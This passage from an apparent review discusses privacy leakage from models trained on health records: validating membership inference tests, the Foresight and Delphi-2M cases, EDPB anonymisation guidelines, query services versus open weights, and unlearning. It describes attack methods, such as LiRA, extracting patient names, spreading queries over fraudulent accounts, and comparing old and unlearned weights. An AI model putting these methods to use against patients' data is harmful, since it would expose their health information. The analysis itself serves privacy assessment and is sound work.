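Calculating the detection limit requires knowing how many of the exposed patients the attack finds. Brännvall and colleagues therefore call for testers to validate each method in advance on cases with known leakage. Regulators in other fields already require such validation. For example, a laboratory that screens meat for drug residues in the EU must show that its method wrongly passes at most 5% of samples over the limit.

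Anonymeter, a tool for testing synthetic data, was checked in a similar way, using datasets in which a known share of the rows were copies of real records. The measured risk mostly rose with that share, but for one of the three attacks it did not on two datasets, where users would have trusted the low readings without the check.

Tests for leakage from models are harder to validate than tests for drug residues in meat. A laboratory can prepare a meat sample with a known amount of a drug, whereas a tester has to create the leakage artificially, and real leakage may behave differently. Results also transfer poorly between datasets. In GRAIMATTER's experiments, many settings that seemed safe on one dataset were very unsafe on another. A validated test may therefore still miss leakage in the next model.

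Testers can check whether a membership inference attack is able to detect training records by adding artificial records, called canaries, to the training data of the model to be released. If the attack misses the canaries, its failure to find real patients is little evidence that they are safe. The share of canaries it finds measures its sensitivity to such records in this model. To apply that result to the patients most at risk, the tester has to assume that they resemble the canaries.

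The measurement view also changes how staff should apply a limit. The larger Osler model met Balachandran's limit, although its margin of error extended above it. The model would have failed under the cautious rule that laboratories call guarded acceptance, which requires the upper end of the margin to be below the limit. This rule also blocks some safe models, especially after small tests, so it gives developers a reason to run larger tests.

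Brännvall's team did not evaluate any test methods for their proposal, and they know of no organisation that validates such methods for others. They suggest an open library of models with known leakage, on which testers could compare their methods. Until something like it exists, operators of secure environments who buy or download a testing tool have to find out for themselves what it can miss.

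### Foresight and Delphi-2M

The best-known decision about a model of this kind was NHS England's pause of the Foresight project in June 2025. Researchers from University College London and King's College London had trained Foresight on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England to predict future health events. They did so inside NHS England's secure environment, for research related to COVID-19, and the model stayed there. After they announced it in May 2025, representatives of family doctors objected that nobody had consulted them about using GP records to train AI. The dispute was about whether the project had proper approval, the first of the Five Safes, rather than about leakage or the result of a test.

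A test of Foresight would also be difficult to interpret. Even if the test used 100,000 patients and the attack flagged everyone exposed, the detection limit would be 0.036%, or about 20,000 people in a training set of 57 million. Because the training data covers nearly everyone in England, inferring membership is less of a danger than retrieving the contents of a record, so attacks that fill in missing values or extract text would be more relevant.

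Delphi-2M had to leave its training environment to be tested on the records of 1.9 million Danes, because Denmark keeps its register data on approved platforms. Such a transfer is a much smaller step than publication. Brännvall and colleagues point out that when the recipient is known and works under comparable controls, an assessor can consider what that recipient knows and can do, whereas with published weights the assessor has to consider attacks by anyone.

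The comparison of Delphi-2M's generated histories with real ones was reassuring, but it does not cover an attacker who has the weights and checks what probability the model assigns to a real participant's history. It is more relevant to a second model, which the team trained only on generated histories. Sharing that model instead would avoid releasing weights computed directly from patients' records. However, DARE UK recommends treating synthetic data as personal data, and a history that Delphi-2M had memorised could pass into the second model through the generated ones. Comparing generated histories with real ones is a suitable test for this, but the comparison would have to be very large to find a handful of copies among 402,799 participants.

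## Legal anonymity and access limits once weights are published

In the EU, a hospital's right to publish a model depends on whether the weights are personal data, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers only personal data. A good test result does not settle whether the hospital may publish. Anyone may copy and reuse anonymous weights without a legal basis. If the weights are personal data, publishing them makes patients' health information public, which the GDPR allows only under narrow exceptions.

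### Means that a recipient is reasonably likely to use

Under the GDPR, information is personal data if someone can identify the person it concerns by means they are "reasonably likely" to use. The EU's Court of Justice has excluded means that are impossible in practice, that take disproportionate time, money or work, or that the law prohibits. Any remaining chance of identification has to be insignificant.

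Whether data counts as anonymous can depend on who holds it. After a bank rescue in 2017, the EU agency for failing banks sent shareholders' comments to the consulting firm Deloitte with the names removed. According to PPC Land, an advertising news site, the EU Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that such comments might not be personal data for a recipient with no reasonable way to identify the writers.

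The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national data protection authorities agree on a common reading of the GDPR, applies this ruling to anonymisation in general in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (7 July 2026). Suppose the agency sends the twelve rows of its cancer register, without names, to a research institute abroad that protects them well. Every row is unique, but the institute's staff know none of the patients. The file may therefore be anonymous for the institute while it remains personal data for the agency. In a similar EDPB example, an institute also considers hackers and accidental recipients. It can disregard patients' friends and relatives, because a leak is unlikely and even a leaked file would be unlikely to reach them.

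This reasoning fails for published weights, because Vera's neighbour and Karl's colleague can download them.

The agency also cannot argue that nobody would bother to attack, as critics of the census reconstruction did. The EDPB advises against relying on a lack of motive, because motives are hard to assess and can change. A technique counts even if the recipient would have to hire someone to use it. The EDPB also expects that time and cost will rarely rule out known techniques, and that AI agents will make them cheaper. This weakens the objection by Jebreel's team that most membership inference attacks cost too much. A ban in a licence does not count as a legal prohibition, because the parties can change or ignore it.

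The guidelines may still change. The EDPB's consultation closed on 30 October 2026, and no new version had appeared by early December. A final text may not appear before autumn 2027, because the EDPB (2026) took until September 2026 to report on another consultation that had closed on 31 October 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), the final text will replace the authorities' 2014 opinion.

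The GDPR may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new definition of personal data that would depend on who holds the data. Member states' drafts dropped it in February 2026, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP reported, and again in May, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). A paper from the Council of the EU describes an alternative, a new article that would move the test of "means reasonably likely to be used" from the preamble into the binding text. On 3 December 2026 Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, described the legislative package containing the proposal as still in the legislative process.

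### Two approaches and three criteria

The guidelines offer two ways to assess a release. In the contextual approach, the publisher examines what each relevant person or organisation knows and can do. This follows the legal standard closely, but a publisher who overlooks someone may wrongly treat the data as anonymous. The simplified approach ignores differences between recipients and assumes that if a realistic method exists, someone can use it. It may instead treat anonymous data as personal. Brännvall and colleagues consider the simplified approach the natural choice for anything published, since anyone may be the recipient.

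Both approaches use the same three criteria, and the twelve rows without names fail them all if anyone can get the file:

| Criterion | The data meets it if | Why the twelve rows fail |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | No combination of values belongs to only one person | Every row is unique |
| No Linkage | Nobody can match a record with other data about the same person | Other files also contain birth year, sex and district |
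| No Inference | Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion from it about one person | Vera's neighbour learns that she has leukaemia |

Data that meets all three is anonymous. Data that fails any of them needs further analysis, for example of whether a unique record can identify a person.

Weights usually contain no rows to isolate or link, so the third criterion, inference, matters most for models. An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it can affect that person's rights and interests, relies on the released data, and could not have come from general knowledge or from data about the population. In the EDPB's example, a bank learns from old loans which customers tend not to repay, and applies this to a new applicant. The old data can still be anonymous, because the applicant was never in it. The same distinction applies to Mary, the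 smoker whose premiums go up after a study in which she took no part.

§ 82 of the guidelines applies the criterion to AI models, which the EDPB regards as data aggregated to represent correlations. A model fails the criterion if someone can prompt it with known facts about a person and obtain a new fact that is specific and meaningful. The new fact can be membership, as in the guidelines' example, where data derived from a rowing club's records reveals that Alex is a member. Learning that someone is in a cancer register would likewise reveal a diagnosis.

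### Comparing releases with and without one person

To decide whether an inference relies on the released data, the publisher should ideally trace how someone would draw it. This is possible for a table but not for a model with 2.2 million weights. For such cases, § 71b provides a comparison in which the publisher produces the release twice, once from the full data and once without the person's records. If the inference works only with the first version, it relies on that person's data.

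The cancer model predicts Vera's leukaemia with confidence only if her record was in the training data, so the inference relies on her record. It predicts Karl's lung cancer about equally well whether or not his record was included, so the inference comes from other patients' data and does not count against the model.

Brännvall and colleagues point out that membership inference and differential privacy both compare a version made with a person's records to one made without them. Under § 71b, the question is whether someone can draw a particular conclusion about Vera from the first version but not the second. In membership inference, the question is whether an attacker can tell the two versions apart at all, and differential privacy limits how far they can differ.

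If nobody can tell a model trained with Vera's data from one trained without it, no conclusion about her drawn from the model can depend on her data. Successful membership inference is therefore a useful warning even where membership itself is harmless, although a detectable difference need not reveal anything that matters to her.

Applying § 71b to a neural network is harder than applying it to a table. Training starts from random weights, so the publisher cannot tell which differences come from Vera's record by comparing one model trained with it and one trained without it. The publisher needs many models of each kind, as in the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA). The comparison also removes all of a person's records, so a privacy guarantee for each letter is not enough to settle the legal question for a patient with fifty letters.

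The guidelines also set no numerical limit on how much a release may change someone's belief about the person. The test in a footnote is whether that belief would be "significantly different" after seeing the release. Differential privacy would allow a numerical limit, but the guidelines do not mention it. Brännvall and colleagues add that the text does not specify whether the release to be compared is the weights or the model's answers.

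### An insignificant risk for every individual

Under § 36, a dataset is anonymous only if the risk is insignificant for every person in it, though some people may be better protected than others. If some people remain identifiable, the whole dataset counts as personal data unless the holder handles their data separately from the rest. An agency can remove Vera's row from a file and publish the rest, but it cannot do the same with a model's weights because no weight is derived from her data alone. One identifiable patient is therefore enough to make the whole model personal data.

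Legal anonymity therefore depends on the most exposed patient, and an attack's average success rate is nearly irrelevant. The model in Aerni and colleagues' example would fail because it left one person with practically no protection, despite a low average success rate.

According to the EDPB, an attack that infers salaries in a large organisation does not count against anonymity if it is right about one employee but the attacker can't tell which one, because it doesn't give sufficient confidence about anybody. Similarly, in the audit by Stibbe and colleagues, the hospital model made confident predictions of only two patients' random labels and got one wrong, so this particular result would probably not make the model personal data. The true positive rate at a low false positive rate is closer to the legal standard than accuracy is, because it measures how often an attacker can be confident.

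Most tests still cannot show that a model meets the standard, because even a test of 100,000 patients can miss some who are exposed, and the law protects each of them. Only a strict differential privacy guarantee covers every patient individually. If authorities insisted on that level of evidence, hospitals could publish hardly any of the models they now train. Authorities are more likely to accept a strong test as evidence that the risk is insignificant, but the guidelines do not specify how strong the test must be.

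### Whether weights are personal data

In Opinion 28/2024, requested by the Irish data protection authority, the EDPB (2024) concluded that a model trained on personal data may itself contain personal data, and that authorities have to decide case by case whether it does. Information about people may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, in a different form from the original but still recoverable. Some models can never be anonymous, such as one built to imitate a particular person's voice.

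For other models, the EDPB sets two conditions for anonymity. For every person in the training data, the likelihood of extracting their data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Filters on a model's answers help only with the second condition. An authority may ask for less testing of a model that only employees can use than of a public one.

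The opinion names differential privacy among the measures to consider and lists five types of attack to test for, including membership inference and reconstruction. Passing such tests shows resistance only to the attacks that the publisher tried. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the measures worked, it may conclude that the publisher has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance. The opinion does not analyse the additional rules for health data.

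The Hamburg data protection authority took a different view in a discussion paper on large language models, which Brännvall and colleagues summarise. It holds that these models do not store personal data, so people have no rights over the model itself, although the GDPR still applies to the training and to what users enter and receive. It also argues that a membership inference attack shows only that a person's data was probably used in training, not that the model stores it.

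By contrast, Nolte, Finck and Meding conclude that a language model is itself personal data if someone can extract memorised personal data from it by means they are reasonably likely to use, and that this affects everyone who uses the model. Veale, Binns and Edwards had argued earlier that models vulnerable to inversion or membership inference could count as personal data.

The evidence on extraction favours Nolte, Finck and Meding for at least some models. The Llama 3 model fine-tuned on Yale hospital records reproduced names from patients' files, although no single weight contains a name. A compressed file has no readable names either, and the EDPB notes that encoded information can still relate to a person. The Hamburg authority is right that membership inference does not prove storage, but § 71b requires only an inference that depends on the person's data. Finding that someone's record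 was in a cancer register can therefore be enough. Most large models probably fall between these cases, so it makes more sense to assess each model than to apply one rule to all of them.

Whether models may leave some research platforms depends on whether they count as personal data. The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation, gives researchers access to health data in secure environments. Under Article 73(2), the national body that grants access reviews each download request so that only non-personal data leaves. Findata's questionnaire for models is one possible form of this review. A language model trained in such an environment could always leave under the Hamburg view, but under the view of Nolte, Finck and Meding it could leave only if nobody can realistically extract patients' data from it.

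The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner, tests anonymity against a "motivated intruder", a reasonably competent person with access to public resources. The test fits weights as well as files, but Brännvall and colleagues note that the regulator's guidance does not cover how to validate it. In the US, the Safe Harbor rule for health data lists identifiers to remove, which gives little guidance on weights because they have no columns. The alternative under the same law, an expert's finding that the risk of identification is very small, suits models better. NIH takes the strictest US position, treating generative models trained on controlled genomic data as derivatives of that data, whether or not a test finds leakage.

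### Query service, known partner or open release

A secure environment protects patients partly by controlling who uses the data and how. Some of these controls can continue after training if the provider does not publish the weights:

| Protection | Query service | Weights shared with a known partner | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved users | The provider decides | The partner's staff | Anyone |
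| Contract | Can bind every user | Binds the partner | A licence, which the provider can't enforce against unknown holders |
| Logging | The provider sees every query | Only if the partner keeps logs | None |
| Limits on queries and answers | The provider sets them | Only if the partner sets them | None |
| Withdrawal | The provider can shut it down, but users keep the answers | The partner can delete its copy | Impossible |
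| Whose means count | Approved users, or everyone if the service is public | The partner and anyone likely to get the weights from it | Everyone |

A query service is not automatically safe. Attackers can spread their queries over many accounts, so a test that assumes one user's allowance can understate the risk. Brännvall and colleagues cite the AI company Anthropic, which in 2026 described campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to train imitations of its models. Attackers can also store the answers and apply a better attack to them later. Doctors who use a query service also have to send their patients' details to the provider, whereas a hospital can run published weights on its own computers.

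Sharing weights with a known partner is a compromise. The provider can assess what the partner knows, and a contract can require security measures, logs and deletion. Under the guidelines, however, contracts only supplement technical measures. If the partner is reasonably likely to pass the weights on to someone who could identify patients, the EDPB considers the weights personal data for both the partner and that recipient. A licence that lets the partner share the model freely therefore leads to much the same assessment as an open release.

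Once a model's weights are published, the provider can rely only on protections it applied beforehand. Limits on the model's answers no longer apply, and attackers do not risk detection because nobody logs their queries.

### Stronger attacks after publication

Anonymous data counts as personal data again if people become identifiable from it. The EDPB notes that the risk of identification tends to rise as techniques improve and more information becomes available, and it recommends regular reassessment. Reassessment works for a query service because the provider can tighten access limits, retrain the model or shut the service down.

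Retesting a model after its weights are published can reveal a privacy problem but cannot fix it. LiRA, a membership inference attack from 2021, was far stronger than earlier attacks. A hospital that published a model in 2020, after testing it against the best attacks then available, could have learned a year later that many more patients were exposed than its tests had shown. It could have taken down its own copy, as the Australian health department took down its billing records in 2016, but it could not have removed the copies others had made.

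The guidelines require publishers to consider "reasonably foreseeable" technical developments. Brännvall and colleagues suggest testing with a stronger attacker than the publisher expects, for example one who knows every training record except the target's. This gives some protection against attackers who know more than expected, but not against better attack methods. A differential privacy guarantee covers both. It is an open question whether the simplified approach requires publishers to allow for attacks that nobody has invented, and Brännvall and colleagues read the text as not requiring it.

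### Erasure requests and unlearning

The GDPR also lets people demand the erasure of their data, for example after they withdraw their consent. The right has exceptions for public health and research, so many patients in a register may not have it, but volunteers in a study often do. Suppose Vera asks for erasure after a hospital has published a model trained on her record. If the weights are anonymous, the hospital has to delete only the records it still holds. If the weights are personal data, it has to erase them too, and because it made them public, it must also take reasonable steps to tell others who process them about her request. But it cannot find everyone who has a copy or make them delete it.

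By then, the hospital may not even be able to tell which case applies. If it has deleted the training data, it can no longer repeat the comparison with and without her record. Under the guidelines, it can then argue that anyone could have drawn the same inference from general knowledge or population data. That argument would work for Karl's lung cancer but hardly for Vera's leukaemia.

Unlearning means removing one person's influence from a trained model. The exact method is to train again without that person's records, which is expensive for a large model. There are two cheaper versions:

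- **Subtracting from sums.** Some simple models depend on the data only through a few totals. A classifier that stores average measurements can subtract one patient's values and obtain exactly the model it would have had without them. This does not extend easily to deep neural networks.
- **Training in parts.** The developer divides the patients into, say, ten groups, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. An erasure request then requires retraining only one of the ten. Each model sees less data, which reduces accuracy on complex tasks, and a rare disease may be missing from most of the groups.

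Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the existing weights so that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the record. Only testing can show whether this worked. According to Brännvall and colleagues, a team led by Hayes found that common tests overestimate the protection because they use the same attack on every record. An attacker who adapts the attack to each record does considerably better.

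Unlearning can also harm other patients. Hayes and colleagues found that two recent approximate methods increased leakage for more than half of the remaining records. Exact retraining without the most exposed records can also expose others.

Once weights are public, unlearning changes only the hospital's own copy. Publishing the corrected version may increase the privacy risk to the person who asked for removal, because anyone who kept the old version can compare the two and may see whose record the hospital removed. If users can only query the model through a service, the provider can replace it without releasing either version, although users who saved earlier answers can still compare them with new ones.

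A hospital can avoid this problem by training with a strict differential privacy guarantee for each patient, because removing Vera's records later would then change little that anyone could detect. The EDPB guidelines do not address whether this satisfies a request for erasure.
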